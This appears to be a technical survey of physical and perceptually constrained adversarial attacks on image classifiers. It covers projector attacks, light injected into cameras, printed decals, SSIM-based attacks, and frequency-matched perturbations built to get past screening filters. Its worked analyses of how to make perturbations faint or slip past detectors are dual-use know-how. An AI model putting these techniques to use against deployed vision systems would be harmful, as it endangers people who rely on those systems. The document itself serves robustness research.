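A projector avoids the problem of a fixed patch because it adds light to a scene and can change the pattern at any time. Its feasible set depends on the surface it lights. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe that set with a model of the projector and camera, and call their attack OPAD. For each pixel, the model is:

g = V · M(f) + b

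Here f is the colour that the computer sends to the projector, and M is the projector's response curve, which turns f into an amount of light. V is a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how strongly the surface returns each colour to the camera and how the colours mix. b is the contribution of the background light, and g is the colour that the camera records.

A projector can't remove light, so OPAD starts from an even grey projection, f₀. The pattern f can then make a point darker than under f₀ by projecting less light there. The reachable set contains every change the attacker can produce by varying f between 0 and 1.

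A greyscale example shows how much the surface matters. Suppose M(f) = f, b = 0.2 and f₀ = 0.5. If the surface's V is 0.5, the starting value is 0.45 and the camera can record anything from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of up to 0.25 either way. If V is 0.05, the largest change is 0.025, or about six brightness levels.

OPAD runs an ordinary attack on the camera's picture and, after each step, moves the result back into the reachable set. If the attack wants to raise the pixel on the responsive surface by 0.35, the steps are:

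1. Add the change to the starting value, which gives 0.80.
2. Run the model backwards to find the projector input, (0.80 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2.
3. Cut this back to 1, the projector's maximum.
4. Run the model forwards again, which gives 0.70, a change of 0.25.

Without this projection step, the search can return colours the projector can't create on that surface. A separate limit, in the 2-norm or infinity-norm, keeps the camera's picture close to the starting picture.

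OPAD models each pixel separately, which helped. It changed the label of a real book to a chosen label in 10 of 15 attempts. An adapted version of an earlier method, which applied one colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded 3 times.

The main experiment used four real objects and four target labels. For each combination, Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran four attacks, using two classifiers and two norms:

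| Object | Target: poncho | Wool | Buckler (a small shield) | Whiskey jug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 16 |

OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 attacks. The norm made almost no difference, with 16 successes of 32 under the 2-norm and 15 of 32 under the infinity-norm. This doesn't prove that the choice of norm is unimportant, because the two budgets may not be equally strict. The classifier mattered slightly more, with 17 successes against one and 14 against the other. The choice of object had a much larger effect.

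Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to optics. A bright red shirt is hard to attack because its red values are already near the maximum, and an apple is hard to attack because it is shiny. They expect fabric and rough surfaces to be easy. The teddy bear doesn't fit this explanation well, since teddy bears are usually made of fabric and this one was the hardest to attack.

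The distance to the target label is probably part of the reason. Three of the mug's four successes were for the whiskey jug, another vessel, and all of the teddy bear's were for wool. A projector may be able to change a surface a great deal and still not produce an image that the classifier labels "buckler". With only four objects, we can't tell from the success rates how much of the effect comes from a distant target and how much from the small range of images the projector can produce.

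The model also implies a possible defence, which is to keep the important parts of an object close to saturation so that a projector has little room to change them. In a test with a stop sign, for example, a pattern designed for one camera sensitivity still worked at three others but failed at the highest setting, where many pixels were saturated.

### Whether a projected pattern can go unnoticed

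Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that the projector attack OPAD cannot be made unnoticeable. They argue that the smallest successful change in a digital attack depends only on the classifier, while with a projector it also depends on the optics. If the projector can produce only a small set of changes, the attacker has to use a stronger pattern. When they tried four strengths on the book, a weaker pattern was enough to get the label "comic book" than to get "pretzel", but both patterns were visible.

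The geometry supports the narrower claim that the optics, like any extra limit, may make the smallest successful perturbation larger. Whether that perturbation is large enough to see depends on the surface, the classifier and the target. The average differences in the paper's examples ranged from 2.1 to 6.9 brightness levels, and the paper didn't report a test with viewers.

In *SPAA* ("stealthy projector-based adversarial attack"), Huang and Ling (2020) tried to make projected patterns as faint as possible. Instead of using OPAD's formula, they trained a neural network for each scene on 500 pairs of projected patterns and photographs. The network predicts what the camera will record and excludes areas that the projector's light can't reach.

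At each of 50 steps, the search checks the predicted picture. If the target label's probability is below 0.9, or the change is smaller than a set minimum, the search strengthens the attack. Otherwise it reduces the change. The minimum is there because the prediction isn't perfect, so a pattern that barely works in simulation may fail in the real scene.

Huang and Ling tested 13 scenes, with ten target labels and one untargeted attack for each. These are the results for the classifier ResNet-18, measured on real photographs. ΔE is a revised version of the CIELAB colour distance:

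| Method | Target label | Any wrong label | 2-norm distance | ΔE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, minimum change of 5 | 73% | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.940 |
| SPAA, minimum of 7 | 92% | 100% | 7.8 | 3.3 | 0.907 |
| SPAA, minimum of 9 | 95% | 100% | 9.6 | 4.1 | 0.874 |
| SPAA, minimum of 11 | 98% | 100% | 11.6 | 4.8 | 0.846 |
| Digital attack, then projection | 41% | 100% | 7.7 | 2.8 | 0.943 |
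| One projected square | 0% | 8% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 0.976 |

With a minimum of 5, SPAA reached the target label far more often than the two-step method in the fifth row and changed the picture less by the 2-norm. The two-step method first attacks the photograph digitally, then looks for a projection to match. In one scene, its digital attack relied on a pattern in a bucket's shadow, where the projector's light couldn't reach. Including the device's limits from the start avoids attacks that the projector can't reproduce. Similarly, enforcing a cap at every step worked better than clipping a finished 1-norm perturbation.

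These figures show that better modelling can make projected attacks fainter, but not that people fail to notice them. Huang and Ling judge visibility from scores such as ΔE and SSIM and from example pictures. The projected square has the best ΔE and SSIM in the table, although they describe it as a strong, less stealthy pattern. As with small patches, averaging over the whole picture hides a conspicuous change in one place.

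The changes are also close in size to the 2 to 4 levels at which Sen and colleagues' typical participant noticed two attack patterns when able to check the original. The 2-norm distance in the table appears to be the average length of a pixel's colour change, in brightness levels. If so, a distance of 6.3 means that each colour value changes by about 3.6 levels when all three change equally.

Both projector studies measure the change from a scene that the projector already lights with plain grey. Anyone in the room when the projector comes on could notice that light, even if the pattern within it is faint. SPAA is evidence that optics does not always rule out a subtle projected perturbation, but neither study has shown a projected attack that goes unnoticed. Huang and Ling also list sensitivity to the surrounding light as a limitation.

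### Light that can only brighten

An attacker who uses light can't directly lower any pixel's value without starting from an even projection. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) studies light sent into the camera itself, where reflections inside the lens lay a coloured pattern over the picture. Every value of the added pattern Δ must be zero or more.

A p-norm charges the same for brightening and darkening, so it gives the search no reason to respect this limit. Man and colleagues replace it with a one-sided penalty that charges more for negative values:

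R(Δ) = exp(−α(Δ + ω)) + exp(β(Δ + ω)) − η

The constants ω and η place the minimum at Δ = 0 and make its value zero. (The paper prints Δ − ω, but only the plus sign puts the minimum there.) With the experiments' settings of α = 8 and β = 2, the formula becomes approximately:

R(Δ) = 0.33 · exp(−8Δ) + 1.32 · exp(2Δ) − 1.65

| Size of the change | Penalty for brightening | Penalty for darkening |
|---|---|---|
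| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 2.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 16.85 |

The penalty is very high for large negative values, but it is only about one and a half times as high for darkening a pixel by 0.1 as for brightening it by 0.1. Because it is a penalty and not a constraint, the search can still return small negative values that the light source can't produce. OPAD's projection step rules such values out.

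The camera can darken the picture indirectly. Automatic exposure responds to extra light by reducing the brightness of everything, and Man and colleagues model this with the factor:

γ = (surrounding light) / (surrounding light + projected light)

If the projected light is a third as strong as the surrounding light, γ is 0.75, and an object pixel outside the pattern falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The attacker can't choose where this dimming happens, so it doesn't replace the missing negative values.

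The penalty limits the power of the light, not its visibility. Man and colleagues set no visibility limit because people usually don't see the images an automated system receives. Their attack only has to be feasible and cause an error, but it still fails in some scenes. In an outdoor test on traffic signs, it produced the target label in none of the attempts at noon, 51% at dusk and 42.9% at night. The surrounding light was ten times as strong at noon as at dusk, which left the projected pattern too weak.

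Resolution also limits the feasible set. From farther away, fewer of the projector's pixels enter the camera, and the pattern becomes a coarse grid. In simulated attacks on an ImageNet classifier, grids of 15 by 15 blocks or more nearly always produced the target label, but success fell sharply at 10 by 10. When any wrong label counted as success, a 3-by-3 grid always worked, and a single block of colour worked in half the cases. A feasible set that is too small for a targeted attack can therefore still be large enough for an untargeted one.

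### Colours that a printer can reproduce

The feasible set for a printed patch depends on the ink and the surface it is printed on. Many attacks penalise unprintable colours, but usually by comparing the patch with a standard list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead measured their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it, and comparing each scanned colour with the one they had requested.

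The median difference was 14.4 on the revised CIELAB scale, and for one colour in twenty it was about 25 or more. Average chroma, which measures how vivid a colour is, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. An attacker who designs a patch without this measurement may rely on colours that will never appear on the patch.

Shrestha and colleagues then designed two kinds of decal with identical settings apart from the colours available. One could use evenly spaced digital colours and the other only colours from the measured set. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, along with the rate for a decal of the same size that nobody had optimised:

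| Model | Digital colours | Measured colours | Decal without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, given the words "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv8n (detection) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Measured colours made the attack stronger on some models and weaker on others. An extra limit can't help a perfect search, but using measured colours can, because they are not a subset of the digital ones. The rates for digital colours also come from decals that the printer couldn't reproduce accurately.

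Success depends on whether the feasible set contains colours that mislead the particular model, and the size of the set is a poor guide to that. When Shrestha and colleagues made the measured colours more vivid, success on SegFormer-B0 hardly changed, so duller colours don't explain the result. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. But three palettes with randomly chosen hues, matched in number, lightness and chroma, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

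Colour was one of several limits. The decals also had to be coarse enough for a camera at altitude to record, and close in colour to a reference design. Another term penalised total variation, but much less where the reference design had an edge. With the paper's setting, the penalty for a change at an edge of strength 0.3 was about 5% of the penalty for the same change in a flat area. This keeps the design's outlines sharp and smooths the areas between them. Because the edges come from the decal's design and not the vehicle underneath, the term helps the decal look like ordinary markings rather than blend into the vehicle.

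In one comparison, applying all the limits together cut the attack's success on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1% for a decal 1.2 metres wide. The number of values the search could choose also fell, from 196,608 to 378. Because several limits changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in success came from the printer.

### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack doesn't prove that the three conditions are incompatible, because the search may have missed a perturbation that exists. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T, they succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, barely more than the 0.3% for the decal without an attack. But the attack loss had risen during the search instead of falling. After they changed the loss and the way the search chose colours, success rose to 5.9% under the same limits on the decal.

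Physical tests have the added problem of small samples. Shrestha and colleagues printed decals, put them on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without a decal. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, the attack never succeeded. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. With no successes in n independent trials, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

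1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 21 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%. If the printed decals worked at the simulated rate, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. If the pairs count as only seven independent trials, the upper limit rises to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take around a hundred usable pairs to distinguish a rate of 12.1% from zero. They also warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors, which they did not test.

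## The cost of subtlety in attack strength and the choice of limit for robustness tests

Even when a subtle perturbation exists, an attacker who uses it usually succeeds less often than with a more visible one. The size of the drop depends on how strict the visibility limit is and which distance defines it, so two experimenters can rank the same attacks in opposite orders if they use different limits or distances. A model's measured robustness also depends on the limit the tester chooses.

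### Success and visibility as a curve

In the penalty form of an attack, each value of λ gives one compromise between success and visibility. To trace the whole trade-off, an experimenter runs the attack on the same pictures with many values of λ and plots the resulting success rates against the average distances. In the budget form, the experimenter varies ε instead.

An attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the curve of success rate against budget in a single run. If it needs distances of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8 on five pictures, its success rate is 60% for a budget of 2 and 80% for a budget of 4. A picture on which the attack finds no successful change counts as a failure at every budget.

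Here are two invented curves:

| Visibility limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% |

If a paper gives only A's result at 4 and B's at 2, readers learn that A succeeds more often and that B is fainter, but not which attack would do better at equal visibility. The full curves show that B is better under tight limits and A under loose ones. The success rates of 91% for Bassett and colleagues' edge-weighted attack and 100% for the fast gradient sign method are single points of this kind.

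### How the choice of distance can reverse a ranking

Equal visibility means equal distance by some formula, and the formula can decide the winner. Take an invented picture of 100 grey pixels, 50 of them sky and 50 hedge, with a loss gradient of size 1 at every pixel. One attack changes all the pixels equally and the other changes only the hedge. The perceptual distance in this example is a 2-norm that first multiplies every change in the sky by 4. Suppose also that the drop in loss needed to cause an error varies evenly from 0 to 500 across the test pictures, so that a drop of 400 fools 80% of them. Changes are in brightness levels:

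| Matched on | Attack | Change per altered pixel | 2-norm | Perceptual distance | Drop in loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm of 40 | Everywhere | 4.0 | 40 | 117 | 400 | 80% |
| 2-norm of 40 | Hedge only | 5.7 | 40 | 40 | 283 | 57% |
| Perceptual distance of 40 | Everywhere | 1.4 | 14 | 40 | 137 | 27% |
| Perceptual distance of 40 | Hedge only | 5.7 | 40 | 40 | 283 | 57% |

The attack that changes everything wins by 80% to 57% when the two attacks are matched on the 2-norm, but loses by 27% to 57% when they are matched on the perceptual distance. The ranking reverses because the perceptual distance counts a change in the sky 4 times as much as one in the hedge. The attacks would tie if that factor were about 1.7, and it takes an experiment with viewers to find out whether the true factor is above or below that.

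### Common faults in comparisons

Distances come in different units, so each method needs its own λ, and tuning methods separately is reasonable. But comparing how visible the results are can be misleading if experimenters pick one setting per method by its success rate. In the invented curves above, both attacks are most successful at a limit of 8, so comparing them there leaves out B's advantage at limits of 1 and 2.

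Averaging distance only over the pictures where an attack succeeds can also mislead. Suppose one attack succeeds on the five easiest of ten pictures, with a distance of 1 on each, and fails on the rest. A second attack succeeds on the same five with the same distance, and on the other five with a distance of 3. The average distance is 1 for the first attack and 2 for the second, although the first did not produce a fainter change on any picture. Comparing distances only on pictures where both attacks succeed removes this effect, and so does using the curve, because it counts failures.

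A comparison of two attacks can depend on who picks the measure, because an attack that lowers a distance during its search will usually score well on that distance, whether or not the distance matches what people see. Scoring both attacks with a measure that neither optimised partly corrects this, though two automatic measures can miss the same visible changes.

### Attacks that optimise SSIM

In Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, a pair of altered handwritten digits shows why researchers turned from norms to SSIM. Both began as the same 3, and their distances from it are almost equal:

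| Attack | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, which penalises the 1-norm and the squared 2-norm | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM attack, started from the elastic net's result | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

According to Hameed and György, the first picture is nearly unrecognisable, while people can easily read the second as a 3. The second picture also has the higher SSIM, as expected, but the digit's legibility is better evidence because the second attack optimised SSIM.

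SSIM is awkward as a limit because the pictures that satisfy it don't form a convex set. In a convex set, every picture on the straight line between two allowed pictures is also allowed, which makes it much easier to steer a search back inside. Hameed and György therefore split SSIM into two factors. With x as the original and y as the altered picture, they are:

S₁ = 1 − (μₓ − μᵧ)² / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

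S₂ = 1 − ‖(x − μₓ) − (y − μᵧ)‖² / (‖x − μₓ‖² + ‖y − μᵧ‖² + C₂)

S₁ compares average brightness, and S₂ compares what remains after subtracting the averages. Within suitable ranges, setting a minimum for either factor gives a convex set, so the attack sets one for each. If the minimums are 0.98 for S₁ and 0.95 for S₂, every allowed picture has an SSIM of at least 0.93. However, some pictures with an SSIM above 0.93 are also excluded. For example, a picture with S₁ = 0.94 and S₂ = 1 has an SSIM of 0.94, but its S₁ is too low.

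The classifier's loss is still not convex, so the method has no guarantee of finding the best perturbation. Hameed and György also average distances only over the pictures on which an attack succeeded. On their digit classifier, projected gradient descent succeeded on 7% of pictures and the other attacks on all or nearly all, so the averages cover very different sets.

### DASH

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, kept the norm-based attacks and used SSIM to decide how to mix them. Their method works in stages:

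1. Run ten existing attacks on the picture, and include the unchanged picture as an eleventh option.
2. Blend the eleven results into a weighted average.
3. Use the blend as the starting picture for the next stage.

If two attacks with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 change a pixel by +7 and −7 levels, the blend changes it by about 3. Changes on which the attacks agree survive, while opposing ones shrink. With three stages there are only 33 weights, and the same weights serve for every picture. The training program adjusts them to lower this loss:

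1.3 · (probability of the true label) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

Lowering the true label's probability from 90% to 10% reduces the loss by 1.04, while letting SSIM fall from 1 to 0.94 raises it by 0.06. The SSIM term therefore only weakly limits the perturbation. Much of the restraint probably comes from the base attacks' own limits (7/255 for those that use the infinity-norm) and from an SSIM threshold that Nafi and colleagues mention for the training.

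Varying the number of stages gives a rough success-visibility curve. These results are for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier (small pictures in 100 classes). The third column averages the success rate without any filter and the rates after four kinds of cleaning, such as JPEG compression:

| Stages | Success without a filter | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 51.9% | 0.985 | 0.003 |
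| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.946 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.932 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 100% | 100.0% | 0.929 | 0.021 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the second stage. Nafi and colleagues suggest that a second stage helps the search escape from poor solutions. It may also simply allow larger changes. If the limit of 7/255 applies from each stage's own starting picture, two stages can change a value by up to 14/255. Testing a single stage with a limit of 14/255 would help to separate the two explanations.

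The comparison with other attacks is fairer than most in one respect. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for each rival and kept the best, but used fixed settings for the attacks inside DASH. Each attack still gets only one point. These are the results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Attack | Success without a filter | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
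| DASH | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.932 | 0.0161 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 78.7% | 0.954 | 0.0206 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 78.4% | 71.0% | 0.869 | 0.0273 |
| AdvAD, based on diffusion models | 66.8% | 62.5% | 0.831 | 0.0265 |

Without a filter, DASH and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeed equally often. The Carlini and Wagner attack is fainter than DASH when measured by SSIM but more visible when measured by LPIPS, so the reversal in the invented example also happens with real attacks.

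The choice of comparison attack matters just as much. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH beats AdvAD by 20.6 percentage points in average success and by 0.11 in SSIM, and the paper's summary emphasises these gains. In the same test, DASH beats the Carlini and Wagner attack by 15.6 points in average success but by only 0.0005 in SSIM.

DASH's clear advantage is that its adversarial images still fool the classifier after cleaning. The Carlini and Wagner loss stops driving changes to the image once the classifier errs, so a slight blur can restore the right label. DASH's loss keeps lowering the true label's probability. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a setting that makes it continue past the point of error too, though the perturbation becomes somewhat more visible, and the attack inside DASH left that setting at zero. Some of DASH's advantage may therefore come from going well past the point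 of error, which doesn't require a mixture of attacks.

Including a distance in an attack's loss doesn't always produce the lowest value of that distance. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the loss, the pictures' LPIPS got slightly worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155. This may be because the two measures have different scales. For the pictures made with SSIM, 1 − SSIM is 0.056, four times the LPIPS value, so an LPIPS term with the same weight would have added a much smaller penalty.

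### Hiding from people and hiding from filters

A program that screens pictures may flag a perturbation that people miss. Many such programs analyze spatial frequency, which is low for coarse detail such as gradual shading in a sky and high for fine detail such as grain. *MANI-Pure* (2025) finds that clean and attacked pictures match at low and middle frequencies but differ at high ones, where common attacks make most of their changes.

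To avoid this mismatch, Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda designed an attack called input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP), published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attack computes a perturbation from the gradient and splits it into coarse and fine wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It then adjusts the strength of these patterns to follow the picture's spectrum.

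An invented picture with three frequency bands shows what this does. Both kinds of noise have a 2-norm of 5.2:

| | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the picture | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Even noise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Even noise as a share of the picture | 3% | 15% | 75% |
| Matched noise | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Matched noise as a share of the picture | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A filter that checks the fine band would easily catch the even noise but probably miss the matched noise. Blurring away all the fine detail removes a third of the even noise but less than 1% of the matched noise, measured by the sum of squares.

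The university reports that IFAP's pictures resembled the originals in structure and texture more closely than those of existing attacks did. It also reports that they still misled a range of networks and withstood JPEG compression and blurring better. Yoshida and Okuda devised one of the measures themselves. It compares the shape of the noise's spectrum with that of the picture's spectrum. IFAP controls that shape, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence about anything else.

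The results are stronger evidence that IFAP gets past simple filters than that it gets past people. The spectrum of a whole picture shows how much fine detail it has, but not where. Noise with the spectrum of a photograph of trees could lie in the sky above them, where a viewer would see it but a check of the overall spectrum might miss it. The leaves could hide an edge-weighted perturbation from viewers, but it could add so much fine detail overall that the check detects it. A study therefore needs separate tests for people and for software, like those Dutta and Zhang ran for their patches.

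The two aims can also conflict. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and uses cosine similarity to compare the step that most increases the classifier's error with the step that most reduces a detector score. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the median similarity for one of the detector's two scores was −0.03. On 1,000 pictures that projected gradient descent had already altered successfully, with a limit of 8/255, it was −0.76, and the directions conflicted in 99.8% of cases.

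For the other detector score, the median on altered pictures was 0.09, so little prevented an attacker from lowering that score. Gradients describe only the effect of a small step, so a perturbation that satisfies both aims may still exist farther away. But an attacker who makes an ordinary successful attack and then tries to hide it from this detector starts at a disadvantage.

### Search difficulty and fixed edge maps

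When an attack does worse under a perceptual limit, there may be few subtle perturbations to find, or the search may have become harder. Only the first means that subtlety itself weakens the attack. The search is often harder because, as Nafi and colleagues point out, a program can't simply clip a picture to an SSIM or LPIPS limit. An experimenter can test for this by allowing more steps or by starting from another attack's result, as Hameed and György did. If the success rate keeps rising, the harder search explains at least part of the drop.

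Edge weights avoid much of this difficulty if the program computes them only once, from the clean picture. Each pixel's limit is then a fixed number, and clipping to it is easy. If the program recomputed the weights after every step, it would have to account for how each change alters the limits of neighbouring pixels. This is especially hard with a Canny detector, because its output is 0 or 1 and small changes to the picture usually don't affect it, so the search has no useful gradient.

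A map that follows the altered picture also lets the attack raise its own limit. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 0.50 everywhere, and each pixel may change by 0.01 plus half its difference from its neighbours. In the first round, the attack changes neighbouring pixels by +0.01 and −0.01, which creates a difference of 0.02 and raises the limit to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Changes of +0.02 and −0.02 then raise the limit to 0.03, and so on. After ten rounds, the wall has speckle of 0.10, or about 25 brightness levels, although the attack has stayed within the limit in every round. With the fixed map, the limit stays at 0.01.

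The same choice arises in other attacks that adapt to a picture's content. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the label a classifier returns. To choose a starting direction, the attack draws noise that is stronger in the frequency bands where the picture varies more, and it computes that variation only from the clean picture.

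A fixed edge map becomes inaccurate if the perturbation is large enough to weaken an edge that was supposed to hide it. Rerunning the edge detector on the finished image would reveal this without letting the attack exploit the result.

### What a norm-bounded test establishes

Testers usually summarize a model's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within a chosen limit. They can't try every perturbation, so they use attacks to find an upper bound and mathematical proofs to find a lower one. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 pictures, and an attack fools it on 30 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and it could be lower because a better attack might fool the classifier on more pictures. If a proof shows that the classifier labels 35 of the pictures correctly under every perturbation within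 the limit, robust accuracy is at least 35%.

Norm limits remain common in current work. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) used projected gradient descent under an infinity-norm limit to attack seven networks guided by brain data and four controls. It kept only the perturbations that changed a correct label. This is sensible for learning which spatial frequencies the networks rely on, but an average perturbation size taken from the same set would have the bias described earlier.

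A proof that a classifier resists every change within a norm limit also covers structured changes within that limit. For example, a classifier that provably resists every infinity-norm change of up to 4/255 resists speckle, outlines and shaded regions of that size. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, even in places where people wouldn't notice them. In the earlier worked example, an edge-weighted attack needed changes of about 25 levels at edges. A guarantee for a 2-norm of 1 covers changes of that size to only about 107 values, or 35 colour pixels, in the whole photograph.

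Raising the norm limit enough to include such changes would also allow speckle of 25 levels in a clear sky. A classifier could then fail the robustness test because of perturbations that anyone would see.

### Whether norm-trained models resist structured changes

Adversarial training with a norm limit may teach a model to resist the patterns that the training attack produces, and the evidence is mixed on how far that resistance extends to other patterns. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested leading defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet pictures, in which the infinity-norm limit was 16/255. Restricting attacks to a frequency band made them stronger only when the band included the low frequencies, so a smaller search space alone did not strengthen them.

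The adversarially trained models were roughly as vulnerable to these coarse patterns as models with no defence. The perturbations were within the competition's limit, and the models' apparent robustness had depended on attacks that used fine detail. The finding did not hold for the best CIFAR-10 defence of the time. The paper's explanation is that such small pictures have too narrow a range of frequencies.

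Hameed and György's digit classifier failed for a different reason. They had trained it with infinity-norm changes of up to 0.3. Projected gradient descent with the settings from training succeeded 7% of the time, while the SSIM attack almost always succeeded. But the SSIM attack had no infinity-norm limit, and in the example of a 3 it changed at least one pixel by 0.99. Its success outside the limit doesn't contradict the 7% success rate within it.

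Adding structure to a perturbation doesn't always help the attacker. Smoothing weakened Zhang and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained model, although their perturbations were not purely coarse, as those in the 2019 experiments were. A tester can't assume that a model that resists one kind of structured perturbation will resist another.

### Perceptual adversarial training

One response is to train against a distance that admits many kinds of change at once. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* does this with LPIPS. Training repeatedly searches for a perturbation that misleads the model while staying within an LPIPS limit, then adjusts the model's weights to give the right label. The paper concludes that the defence also works against kinds of attack not used in training, and that an LPIPS limit approximates the set of perturbations that fool a model and escape human notice.

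The first conclusion is easier to accept, because training on varied changes can make a model more resistant even if LPIPS is an imperfect measure of human perception. The second depends on how closely LPIPS matches human judgments, and Fazlija and colleagues found little agreement between the two for several newer attacks.

### Limits based on the direction of a change

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, ask how far each perturbation moves the picture towards another class, whether or not anyone can see it. In their main example, Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change a photograph of a rose hip by an infinity-norm of 240/255, and it still shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else, so no infinity-norm limit can admit the first three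 changes and exclude the fourth.

Their measure, projected displacement, uses training pictures with other labels as landmarks. For a picture x, a perturbation r and a landmark z, the program finds how far r moves x in the direction of z and divides this by half the distance from x to z. Movement away from z counts as zero. The threat of r is the largest result over all the landmarks:

threat(r) = largest value of (r · u) / (0.5 · ‖z − x‖₂), where u = (z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂

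Take an invented picture of two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), with landmarks at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The distances are 0.4 and 0.5, so the divisors are 0.2 and 0.25. All three perturbations below have a 2-norm of 0.10:

| Perturbation | Result for the first landmark | Result for the second landmark | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.06, −0.08) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (−0.10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

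A threat of 1 means that the perturbation covers half the distance towards some landmark. An ImageNet picture has 49,950 landmarks, 50 for each of the other 999 classes. The allowed perturbations form a convex set, which avoids the problem with SSIM. If a perturbation has a threat of 0.50 and the limit is 0.25, halving the perturbation brings it within the limit. Muthukumar and colleagues note that methods for doing this with learned perceptual distances are only approximate and usually slow.

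To test the measure, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the results with changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. Many of the corruptions had infinity-norms as large as those of the class-changing ones. Projected displacement separated the two groups much better, and did about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned to human judgements of similarity. The separation isn't perfect, since the motion blur on the rose hip has a threat of 1.30, above their threshold of 1 between low and high threats.

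Projected displacement doesn't measure visual subtlety. Obvious noise can get a low score because it doesn't resemble any other class. One version uses a segmentation to count only changes to the main object. The score for a corruption confined to the background then falls from 1.4 to 0, so an attacker could repaint the whole background without adding to the score. This version is suitable for testing whether the model still recognises the object, but not whether a person would notice the attack.

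Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust accuracy, where they say progress has levelled off in recent years. They compared an infinity-norm limit of 16/255 with the same limit plus one on projected displacement:

| Model | Infinity-norm limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
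| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Every model necessarily improved, because a second limit can only reduce the perturbations available to the attacker. The change in ranking is more informative, with XCiT-L12 moving from below ViT-S-ConvStem under the norm limit alone to above it under both limits.

The figures in the second column are probably too high. To produce them, Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack under the infinity-norm limit and then moved the finished perturbations inside the second limit. As with the capped 1-norm attacks, an attack can look much weaker when its perturbations are adjusted afterward than when the search respects the limit throughout. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to a limit often give lower and more accurate estimates, and they invite others to design such attacks.
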